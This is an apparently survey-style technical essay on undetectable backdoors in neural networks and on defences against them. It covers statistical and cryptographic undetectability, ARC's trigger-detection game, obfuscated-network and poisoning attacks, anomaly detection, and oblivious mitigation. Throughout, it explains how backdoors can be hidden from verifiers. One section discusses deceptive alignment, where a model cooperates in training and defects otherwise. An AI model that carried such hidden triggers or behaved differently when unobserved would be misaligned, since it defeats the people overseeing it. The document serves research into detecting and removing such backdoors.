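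By the strict definitions, the two kinds of network aren't statistically or even computationally indistinguishable. Bogdanov and colleagues call the backdoor statistically undetectable because their definition requires only that the statistical distance tend to zero. The difference between the definitions hardly matters for a verifier with a single model, since its false-alarm and miss rates still sum to about 0.997.

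It matters more to a verifier that inspects many models. Suppose a trainer has altered either all of its K models, with a new key for each, or none of them. The Rényi divergences of independent models add up, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. The distance for K models is therefore at most √(KD/2), or about 0.005√K in the example. It grows with the square root of K, whereas Srivastava's general bound for independent samples grows almost in proportion to K at first. Adding up the squared weights of all the models gives the following results:

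| Number of models | Upper limit for any test | Advantage of the squared-weight test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | none | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | none | more than 0.999 |

Few trainers produce 100,000 separate models of this kind, and copies of one model don't count. But the trainer has to use a new key each time. Two honest first layers almost never have a solution in common, because each layer has vastly fewer solutions than there are patterns, so an unlimited verifier could detect a reused key from two models. The key might still be hidden from efficient verifiers, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

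### The experiments, and current language models

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A random first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and later layers turned these into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to represent the picture's content. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. The researchers made the pictures greyer to leave room for a large multiple of the key, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 percent. In their illustration, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

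This shows that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful, but not that the backdoor is statistically undetectable. The researchers leave the exact distance for these dimensions to future work. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is 0.57, and the squared-weight test already has an advantage of about 0.16. An honest first layer of this size almost certainly has no sign pattern that shifts all 256 outputs by less than a tenth of the usual amount, so a verifier with unlimited computing power could detect any backdoor key that does this by finding the key.

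A second set of experiments used a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The key's shift was smaller by a factor of two to four hundred million than the best shift found by three other algorithms. The weights leading to each output also passed a standard test for a bell curve. But these keys are far stronger than the theorem allows. An honest layer with 10 outputs has a sign pattern this good with probability below 10^−70, so exhaustive search would expose the altered layers. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that keys this strong are no longer statistically hidden, but think it plausible that efficient verifiers still can't detect them. If so, the strongest backdoors in the experiments are computationally hidden, like those of 2022.

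Numerical precision also limits the theoretical figures, because a shift of 10^−3,000 requires weights with thousands of digits. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding the weights would raise the shift in the example to around 0.00002. This is still much smaller than the shift of 10 that outsiders can reach, so the backdoor would survive in a weaker form. Rounding can't make the backdoor easier to detect, because a verifier could have rounded the weights itself.

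Current language models don't meet the conditions. Their first layer assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a list of numbers learned in training. Adding +1 or −1 to every entry of a token sequence's usual numerical representation doesn't give another text. The later layers are often designed to discard information. For example, normalisation removes the overall size of a list of numbers, so it can map distant points to the same point. Even the Fashion-MNIST network had to produce embeddings instead of classifying images directly, because reducing its output to ten numbers, one per class, would have broken the second condition.

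The conditions serve different purposes. Undetectability requires only the random first layer. The key works as long as the later layers don't stretch distances too much. The requirement that they don't shrink distances is used to prove that outsiders can't find similar pairs. If a network violates only this last requirement, its trainer can still have an undetectable key, but outsiders may be able to find such pairs just as well without it. The result also applies to random compression on its own, so a system that compresses data this way before any learning could have the same backdoor. Extending the result to a language model would require a different construction.

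### Checking where the random numbers came from

If the weights contain almost no trace of the key, the verifier needs evidence about how the trainer chose the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to guard against backdoors that tamper only with the trainer's random choices: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers generate them jointly.

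A short random seed makes the first option practical. The verifier picks 256 random bits, and the trainer uses a public pseudorandom generator to stretch them into the first layer. Since training never changes this layer, the verifier can regenerate it and compare the weights without checking any of the training. A trainer that starts from a secret pattern would need a seed that produces a matching layer, and almost certainly none exists. Trying many seeds doesn't help, because each one gives the trainer the same lattice problem that everyone else faces. Adding the 256 bits to the verifier's view raises the distance between the honest and altered cases from about 0.003 to nearly 1. The method assumes the trainer has limited computing power, since an unlimited trainer could find a key to any honest network.

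In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to fix the seed without the verifier's help. The trainer computes it by applying a cryptographic hash function to the training data and a 32-bit number of its choice. The seed then determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Choi et al. point out that checking only whether the initial weights look random is too loose a test, because a dishonest trainer can pass it with weights chosen for its own purposes.

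In joint coin-flipping, neither side has to trust the other. The trainer commits to a random string, the verifier replies with its own, and the trainer reveals its string. The seed is the bitwise XOR of the two strings. The commitment keeps either side from adapting its string to the other's. With several servers, the seed is random as long as one of them is honest. A party that sees the result before the others can still break off and demand another attempt.

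Training changes every layer of most networks, so checking the initial weights isn't enough. A dishonest trainer could start from the right weights and depart from the agreed procedure later. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* shows, without revealing the data or the weights, that a model results from a given training procedure. Under the definition in *ZKBoost* (2026), any trainer who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the procedure yields the model.

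An altered network can still pass a proof of training if the proof doesn't cover where the random numbers came from. In the protocol of *zkDL* (2023), the trainer commits to the initial weights and the data, and the proof covers only what happens after that. A trainer with a secret pattern could commit to the altered first layer, train honestly and give a valid proof. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) combines proofs of training with a public source of timestamped random bits, which the trainer uses to order the data. Deriving the initial weights from such a source as well would prevent the trainer from substituting altered ones.

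Another obstacle is that zero-knowledge proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). The paper's system instead records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of the updates, about 1 percent in its tests. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. At that sampling rate, if the system picks updates independently, it has a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 500 improper updates, but only a 1 percent chance of replaying any particular update. A backdoor that needs only a few improper updates could therefore go undetected.

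The system also relies on a protected program and assumes that the trainer can't modify it. Its verifier starts with the initial weights, so the system can't show how the trainer chose them. Combining the system with a jointly generated seed would cover both initialization and training. Choi and colleagues warn that their statistical checks, which require less computation, don't detect small additions to the training data or small changes to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor.

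All these methods compare what the trainer did with a procedure that both sides have agreed on. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the manageable case, in which a customer knows how to train the model and pays someone else for the computation. It is much harder to check a trainer that also supplies the expertise, as leading AI developers do. Such a trainer designs the procedure itself and could hide a secret in a fixed matrix or a supposedly arbitrary constant. A verifier would then have to ask where every number without an evident justification came from.

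## Recognising a backdoor trigger at the moment it is used

A backdoor does no harm until someone uses it, and the trigger is then part of the model's input. A verifier that cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor might still detect that a particular input sets one off, and block the model's answer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) analyse this possibility as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). They find that, for some classes of models, a verifier with unlimited computing power wins almost every time, while an efficient verifier can do no better than guess.

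### The game

A model here is a function that outputs 0 or 1 for each input. The attacker and the verifier both know the class F it belongs to, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The attacker also knows the verifier's strategy.

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
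4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the verifier receives f and a fresh random input from D, and on tails it receives f* and x*.

The verifier has the function's full description and can request random inputs from D, along with the function's answers to them. It wins if it accepts the original pair or rejects the backdoored one, and it wins by default if f* breaks the rules of step 3. Because the coin is fair, the probability of winning is one half plus half the advantage.

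Without the random draw in step 2, the verifier's task would usually be hopeless. An attacker could take any two functions that disagree only on a few rare inputs, call either one the original, and choose one of those inputs as the trigger. The verifier could not tell from the functions alone which was the original.

An example by Christiano and colleagues shows that the order of the steps also matters. Suppose that each function in F returns 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on all others, and that D is uniform. The attacker picks f before x* is drawn, so f almost certainly returns 0 on x*. The backdoored function must then return 1 on x*, and the verifier can win nearly every game by rejecting whenever the output is 1. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose the f that returns 1 on x*, and then an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored,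 the verifier would almost always see a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, so it could only guess.

### A verifier with unlimited computing power

Whether an unlimited verifier can win depends on how flexible the class F is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, functions that answer 1 inside a single interval of the number line and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can give any combination of answers on two points, but they can't answer 1 on the outer two of three points and 0 on the middle one, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. For neural networks, the VC dimension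 is similar to the number of parameters.

The VC dimension d determines how many examples a learner needs. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth gave a method that takes a function's outputs on m − 1 random inputs and predicts its output on another. The prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m.

The verifier uses this method to estimate what the original function would have answered. Since f* rarely differs from f, a modest sample of its answers probably contains none of the attacker's changes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the strategy is as follows:

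1. Draw 2,000 random inputs with the answers of the function received.
2. Use them to predict the answer on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat this with new samples, say 2,500 times.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer that the function actually gives.

If the verifier received the original function, each prediction is wrong with probability at most 10/2,001, or about 0.5 percent. The probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most twice that, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent.

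If the verifier received the backdoored function, a prediction can go wrong in two ways. First, the sample may include an input whose answer the attacker changed, which has probability at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20 percent. Over 2,500 independent samples, the chance that this spoils a quarter or more of the predictions is about 4 in a million. Second, the method may err on a sample with no changed answers, and the chance that this spoils a quarter or more of the predictions is at most 2 percent. With a miss rate of about 2 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the verifier wins with probability at least 0.985.

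The second of these bounds relies on the trigger x* being random. The method errs on few inputs drawn from D, but an attacker who could choose x* might choose one of those inputs.

No verifier can guarantee a win probability above 0.99955 for these values. Suppose the attacker picks ten inputs that the class shatters, and D gives nine of them probability 0.0001 each and the tenth the remaining 0.9991. The original function answers 0 on the common input and has random answers on the rare ones. If the trigger is one of the nine rare inputs, the attacker reverses only that answer. The verifier sees random answers on those nine inputs with either function, so it can only guess which one it has. If the trigger is the common input, no valid f* exists, because changing that answer would affect 99.91 percent of inputs drawn from D. The verifier has to guess in 0.09 percent of games, and it loses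 half of those.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, in general, the best strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε or one half, whichever is larger; guessing always achieves one half. The guaranteed win probability therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d (ε = o(1/d)).

Rare triggers help this verifier, although they defeat one that tests a model on random inputs. The rarer the attacker's changes are, the larger the sample the verifier can draw without including one. But the changes may have to be extremely rare. With a VC dimension of a billion, the lower bound is better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 30 billion.

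A verifier can also have a high win probability without being able to recognise most backdoors. In the example with ten inputs, the verifier wins mainly because the attacker usually has no valid move. If the attacker could wait for one of the nine rare inputs, the verifier could only guess.

False alarms are a further difficulty, because the game presents a trigger half the time and triggers can be much rarer in real use. If one input in a million is a trigger and the verifier flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

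An appendix to the preprint, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), gives a second strategy that doesn't require the verifier to relearn the function from scratch. The verifier picks a random function from F, favouring those that rarely disagree with the one it received, and rejects the suspicious input if the two functions disagree on it. This is worse than the first strategy by only a logarithmic factor. In both strategies, the verifier replaces a slightly odd function with a more typical one nearby.

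### When an efficient verifier can relearn the function

The 2,500 samples in the example require only five million evaluations of the function. Most of the computation goes into making the predictions, because the method of Haussler and colleagues searches through exponentially many possibilities.

For some classes, an efficient learning algorithm can take its place. A class is efficiently *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. With high probability, the algorithm must produce a program that agrees with the function on all but a small share of inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient verifier can defend every such class, as long as ε is smaller than one over some polynomial.

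The converse is false, because a class can be easy to defend even if it is impossible to learn efficiently. An extreme example is a collection of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs. Any two of them disagree on about half the inputs, so the attacker can never find a valid f*, and the verifier wins by always accepting. Writing down such a function takes an exponentially long table, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions has the same property.

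### A program with one changed answer

No efficient verifier does noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist.

An *indistinguishability obfuscator* rewrites a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them was obfuscated. The definition does not guarantee this for circuits that differ on even one input. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

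The second ingredient is a *puncturable pseudorandom function*, a keyed function C_K whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key K. The owner of K can also make a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. To an efficient observer who has only the punctured key, the output at that input still looks like a coin toss.

The construction in *How to Construct Random Functions* already allows puncturing. It places the key at the root of a binary tree, and a pseudorandom generator stretches the value at each node into values for its two children. The bits of the input determine a path from the root to a leaf, whose value is the output. To puncture a function of three-bit inputs at 101, the key's owner hands over the values at nodes 0, 11 and 100. Anyone can compute seven of the eight leaves from these values, but not the one at 101. With 128-bit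 inputs, a punctured key contains 128 values.

In the game, the attacker makes D uniform, picks a random key K, and lets f be an obfuscated version of C_K. After x* is drawn, the attacker writes a program that has the *wrong* answer for x* hard-coded and uses the key punctured at x* for all other inputs. The obfuscated version of this program is f*, which disagrees with f only on x*, one of 2^n inputs.

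To prove that an efficient verifier can't tell the two cases apart, Christiano and colleagues go from one to the other in three steps:

1. They begin with f and a fresh random input. Replacing that input with x* changes nothing, because the attacker chose f before the draw and x* is also a random input.
2. They replace f with an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the *correct* answer for x* written into it. This program gives the same answers as C_K on every input, so the obfuscator hides the replacement, provided the attacker has padded the circuits to the same size.
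3. They reverse the written answer, which turns the program into f*. Suppose an efficient test noticed this. Someone with the punctured key and a bit that is either the correct answer or a coin toss could write that bit into the program, obfuscate it and run the test. This would separate the correct answer from a coin toss with half the test's advantage, which the puncturable function rules out.

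Each step adds at most a negligible amount to the verifier's advantage, so the total is negligible too.

An unlimited verifier wins the same game almost every time. If each circuit is described by a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, because shattering d inputs takes 2^d different functions. With 128-bit inputs, ε is 2^−128, and the unlimited verifier loses with probability at most about 4 × 10^−32. It could usually try every key until it found one whose function matched the program almost everywhere, and then compare that function's answer with the program's on the suspicious input.

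The limit assumes that both efficient obfuscators and one-way functions exist. If P equalled NP, an efficient obfuscator would exist, since it could replace each circuit with the alphabetically first equivalent circuit of the same size. But one-way functions would not exist, and an efficient verifier could learn every small circuit and win. Researchers have far fewer candidates for obfuscators than for one-way functions, so this limit is more likely to fail because an assumption is false than one that needs only one-way functions.

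It is still unclear how far beyond learnable functions, towards general circuits, the verifier can succeed. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient verifier can defend Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth. Efficient algorithms can't learn these circuits if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard.

### Other gaps between unlimited and efficient parties

Christiano and colleagues compare their result with two earlier results on adversarial examples. They say that in both, defence is statistically possible but computationally hard, though this is true of only one.

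Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a classification task that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately but not robustly. A learner with unlimited computing power can find a robust classifier from a polynomial number of examples, but an algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages needs exponentially many queries to find one, even if each average is extremely precise. This result needs no hardness assumption, but it doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, obtained a similar gap from a standard cryptographic assumption.

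In the other result, the attacker must solve the hard problem. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attach a digital signature to each input, and their classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker with unlimited computing power can alter the input and forge a new signature, but an efficient attacker cannot. Garg and colleagues point out that computational limits protect their classifier, whereas they obstruct the learner in the work of Bubeck's group. An algorithm that broke the cryptography would therefore destroy the robustness of Garg's classifier but improve robustness in Bubeck's setting.

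Obfuscation can also hide a backdoor from a verifier that has no suspicious input to examine. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that honest developers obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets and training data. The developer converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest developer adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it. The check reads the least significant bits of each input and activates the backdoor only if some of these bits are a seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into a string stored in the circuit, and the others are a valid signature of the rest of the input.

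No efficient test would detect the change if the stored string were replaced with a truly random one. Almost certainly, no seed would produce that random string, so the check would never succeed and the circuit would compute the same function as the honest one. The obfuscator would hide the difference between the two circuits. The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

A verifier might still catch this backdoor at the moment of use by replacing the input's least significant bits with random ones and checking whether the answer changes, since an honest model's answer hardly depends on them. Kalavasis and colleagues say that attackers could adapt the construction to the defences discussed in their paper. This check is useless against the punctured program, because the function's answers on neighbouring inputs are unrelated.

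### Reading the path through a decision tree

A verifier can sometimes recognise a trigger by looking at how the model computes its answer, without relearning anything. Christiano and colleagues prove this for decision trees when D is uniform. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer.

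If a path checks k different bits, a fraction 2^−k of all inputs reaches its leaf. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of the total, where k and k* are the lengths of x*'s paths in the original and backdoored trees. Since the trees may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the two paths can't both be short.

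Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that ε is just below 10^−10. The two paths must then check at least 34 bits between them. Less than 1 percent of random inputs follow a path with 17 or more checks in the original tree. So with probability above 99 percent, the path in the original tree has at most 16 checks, which leaves at least 18 for the path in the backdoored one. A verifier can therefore win at least 99 percent of games by running the tree once and rejecting if it counts 17 or more checks, without drawing any samples.

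Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*. Thomas Read gives an example of why one may be difficult to find for other kinds of model. His Boolean formula equals "x_n and x_(n−1)" on every input except the trigger, whose first n − 1 bits are 1 and whose last bit is 0. He arranges the formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs on at least one in eight random inputs, so no single gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger. If the verifier rewrites the formula in a simpler form, one part computes "the first n − 1 bits are all 1", which is true on the trigger and on almost no random input. The verifier would thus have to simplify the formula before looking for anything unusual.

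### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when it sees signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing. Hilton (2024), in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, explained this concern by noting that current training methods improve a model's average behaviour on training inputs but give no good guarantee for the worst case.

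In the analogy, the original function is a model that always cooperates, and the backdoored function is one that cooperates only in training. The trigger is an input on which the second model defects. A verifier that recognised such inputs could intervene before the model acted, even if it could never tell beforehand which kind of model it had.

The clearest weakness of the analogy is that it assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the voting defence seems to exploit this weakness. The defence also relies on learning a new model, which could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Choosing a more typical function nearby may not help either, because training tends to favour more general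 ways of thinking, and the deceptive one could be more general.

The Center argues that ε should at least be small compared with 1/d. If it were large, the cooperative and deceptive models would often disagree during training, and training would remove the deception. This assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But the argument excludes only values well above 1/d. With d training examples and ε = 1/d, the training set would contain no disagreements about 37 percent of the time, and no verifier in the game could guarantee an appreciable advantage. The theorem becomes useful only when ε is far below 1/d, and training on d examples doesn't ensure that. However, real networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, which would also help a defence based on learning.

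The negative result is also hard to apply to trained models. It shows that no efficient strategy works for every small circuit, but the circuits in the proof are obfuscated programs whose outputs look random. Nobody would train a model to behave like that, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They consider obfuscation in a looser sense much more plausible, because researchers still struggle to understand trained networks' internals. However, this difficulty reflects current methods, and no theorem implies that it will last.

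A verifier may also know more than the one in the game. The attacker needed the full key K to write its program, and a verifier with K could recognise the trigger at once by comparing C_K(x*) with the program's answer. Nobody can inspect a secret attacker's work, but a developer can record its own training runs. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a version of the game in which the verifier sees a record of the attacker's computation. In other versions, the original function is learned from a dataset, or the attacker has limited computing power.

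The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later plan along these lines. Researchers hope to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the model, and use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour without relying only on samples. The author describes this as a personal view of the organisation's work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former member of the group explains why he became sceptical that its research would succeed.

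### Backdoors that come from training data

In the game, the attacker can write any function in the class directly into the model. Many real attacks instead *poison* the training data by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave on certain inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot produce the same gap between attacker and verifier.

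The proof covers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger influences training only through the labels of the examples. Training on these examples produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and on little else. A verifier with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers, so an efficient verifier can learn any rule that efficient training can install. The proof does not cover attackers who choose the weights or the training randomness, or who optimise the training inputs using a secret key.

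Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the verifiers' models did so with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored about 50 percent on new lists under this rule, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

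The theorem assumes that the verifier has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the verifier sees only one suspicious input, and a real verifier may not know any triggers before the first attack. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative triggers.

In another experiment, the verifier had to find the triggers. A text was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. An existing search method called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the verifier tried them on the backdoored model. For k up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For k between 3 and 8, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for k = 10, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo searched for texts that made the model more likely to produce one fixed sentence, so the experiment assumed that the harmful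 output was known in advance.

The theorem has little bearing on deceptive alignment, where no one labels the inputs on which a model should defect and a verifier has no known triggers to learn from.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which needs no examples of triggers, tries to flag inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same features of its parameters as its behaviour on trusted data. The method achieved an AUROC above 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor, which guarantees a cut-off with an advantage of at least 0.8. It worked even where attackers had disguised the model's internal activity well enough to defeat other detectors. Earlier experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) had less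 consistent results. Their detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well in some cases but not in others.

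## Removing a backdoor that cannot be detected

If a verifier cannot tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, its verdicts will often be wrong. But a customer may not need a verdict, because it would be enough to process every model in a way that removes any backdoor and does no harm if there is none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without first looking for germs. They prove that it is possible for some tasks, even when no efficient verifier could detect the backdoor.

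### Correcting a linear function with random queries

The method goes back to 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and arithmetic wraps around at 101, as hours on a clock do at 12. The correct answer to an input x is f(x) = 7x. The verifier knows that f multiplies its input by some fixed number, but not that the number is 7. The verifier has a model that is right on every input except 5, where an attacker has changed the answer from 35 to 90, so the model is wrong on about 1 percent of inputs.

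To find the answer for 5, the verifier picks a random number r, queries the model on 5 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Because f is linear, f(5 + r) − f(r) = f(5). If r is 40, the model returns 12 for 45 and 78 for 40. The difference is −66, which wraps around to 35.

The method fails only if one of the two queries hits the corrupted input, which happens when r is 0 or 5. The chance is 2/101, or about 2 percent. In general, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. If the attacker has corrupted 1 percent of inputs, each query has a 1 percent chance of hitting one, whichever inputs the attacker chose. The chance of an error is therefore at most 2 percent. If the verifier repeats the procedure with 11 random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 3 in 100 million.

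In this small example, the verifier could work out the 7 from a single correct answer. The method is more useful when the input is a list of 1,000 numbers, each with its own multiplier. Learning all the multipliers then takes about 1,000 examples with known answers, but correcting one answer still takes only 22 queries and no examples.

The verifier has to pick r after the attacker has fixed the model and the input. The model must also answer each query separately, because a remote service that remembered earlier queries could subtract r from x + r and recognise x.

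### Replacing the whole model or a single answer

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, letting the attacker supply any model whose error on ordinary inputs is below an agreed limit. A removal method is secure if its output has nearly the same distribution whichever of these models the attacker supplies. *Global mitigation* outputs a new model, while *local mitigation* outputs only the answer to one input, as in the linear example. Either should require fewer resources than training a new model, since a verifier with enough examples could always discard the suspect model and train a new one.

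The global method applies to inputs with n entries, each +1 or −1, where all inputs are equally likely. A parity is now the product of a fixed subset of the entries, and every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. The correct function must be close to a *Fourier-heavy* one, in which each weight is either zero or at least some number τ in size. For τ = 0.3, the method works as follows:

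1. Check on labelled examples that the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025. Its weights then differ from those of the Fourier-heavy function by at most 0.1.
2. Query the model with the algorithm behind the Goldreich–Levin theorem, which lists every parity with a weight of at least 0.2 and none with a weight below 0.15. Parities that belong to the Fourier-heavy function have a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, and all others have at most 0.1. The list is therefore the same for every model that passes the first step.
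3. Discard the model and estimate the weights of the listed parities from fresh labelled examples.

The attacker can influence the new model only through the list, and every accurate model leads to the same list, except with negligible probability.

Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few entries. But the method requires very accurate models. For decision trees of depth 10 on inputs with 1,024 entries, τ is 1/512, and the theorem covers only models that are wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. The method's advantage over retraining is that it is efficient in a case where researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn the function from random examples. This advantage depends on the conjecture, but the method's security does not.

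### Functions of real numbers

The local methods apply when the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball, and the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The verifier can't just add a random r to x, because the sum may lie outside the region. Sums that stay inside may not be evenly distributed, so the attacker might have corrupted the places where they tend to fall.

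In the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the verifier instead picks a random point in the region and draws a line from x through that point to the edge. It then picks a second point on the line so that this point too is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. If the correct function is linear, its values change at a constant rate along the line, so the verifier can use the values at the two points to calculate the value at x. It repeats this with many lines and takes the median of the results.

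This method loses precision in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies within 0.07 percent of its radius from the surface. If x is at the centre, the two points are typically about a thousandth of the radius apart, and extending the graph back to the centre magnifies errors roughly a thousandfold. To guarantee a corrected answer within δ of the truth in n dimensions, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on at least 99 percent of inputs. For n = 1,000, ordinary answers must be 20,000 times as precise as corrected ones. The attacker can still steer the corrected answer within δ of the truth. A second method reduces the loss of precision and removes any systematic bias, but it needs labelled examples whose errors are harmless random noise.

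About 6,400 queries keep the chance of failure below 0.02 percent, regardless of the number of entries n in the input.

For a polynomial of degree d, the verifier uses d + 1 points on each line, and the loss of precision is much greater. With quadratic functions of 1,000 inputs, ordinary answers must be about 400 billion times as precise as corrected ones. Some loss is unavoidable when the verifier can only query the model. Let |x| be the distance of a point x from the centre of a ball with radius 1. The polynomial (1 − |x|²)⁵ equals 1 at the centre, but in 1,000 dimensions it is below 10^−14 on more than half of the ball. If a model always returns 0, a verifier that queries it at random practically cannot tell whether the correct answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

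### Attackers with unlimited computing power

All these guarantees hold for every sufficiently accurate model, however the attacker found it. The attacker may therefore have unlimited computing power, and the proofs need no cryptographic assumption. The verifier runs efficiently and needs only black-box access to the model. The guarantees hold whether the backdoor is hidden computationally or statistically, because the verifier never looks for it.

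The verifier can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, but in general it must assume that the correct function is close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy. It must also assume that the attacker hasn't tampered with the examples that define what is correct. The attacker here chooses the input, as the holder of a backdoor key would, but has no influence over the correct function. In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chose the function and the trigger was random.

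### Adding noise and training further

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered *randomised smoothing*, a simpler defence that requires no algebraic structure. The verifier runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers. If a loan applicant has hidden a signature in the last digits of the requested amount, the noise will change those digits and destroy the signature.

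The verifier needs to know how much the attacker can change an input, because the noise has to be slightly larger than that. An attacker who knows what kind of noise to expect can make a larger change, or concentrate it in fewer entries. Noise strong enough to stop every such change may make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker has corrupted the inputs around a given input. In the 2024 paper's example, a tax office buys a fraud-detection model from a supplier that has secretly whitelisted some people. The supplier can make the model approve a whitelisted person's return and every return that closely resembles it. All the noisy copies of that return then get the same wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. To defeat random queries across the whole input space, the supplier would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs,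 and an accuracy test would reveal this.

A customer who trains the model further may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can be built to survive updates by gradient descent, the standard training method. They left open how far this is possible for their white-box backdoors. Retraining only the weights that combine the features doesn't remove the Fourier-feature backdoor, because the key reverses the features themselves.

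### When mitigation can succeed and detection cannot

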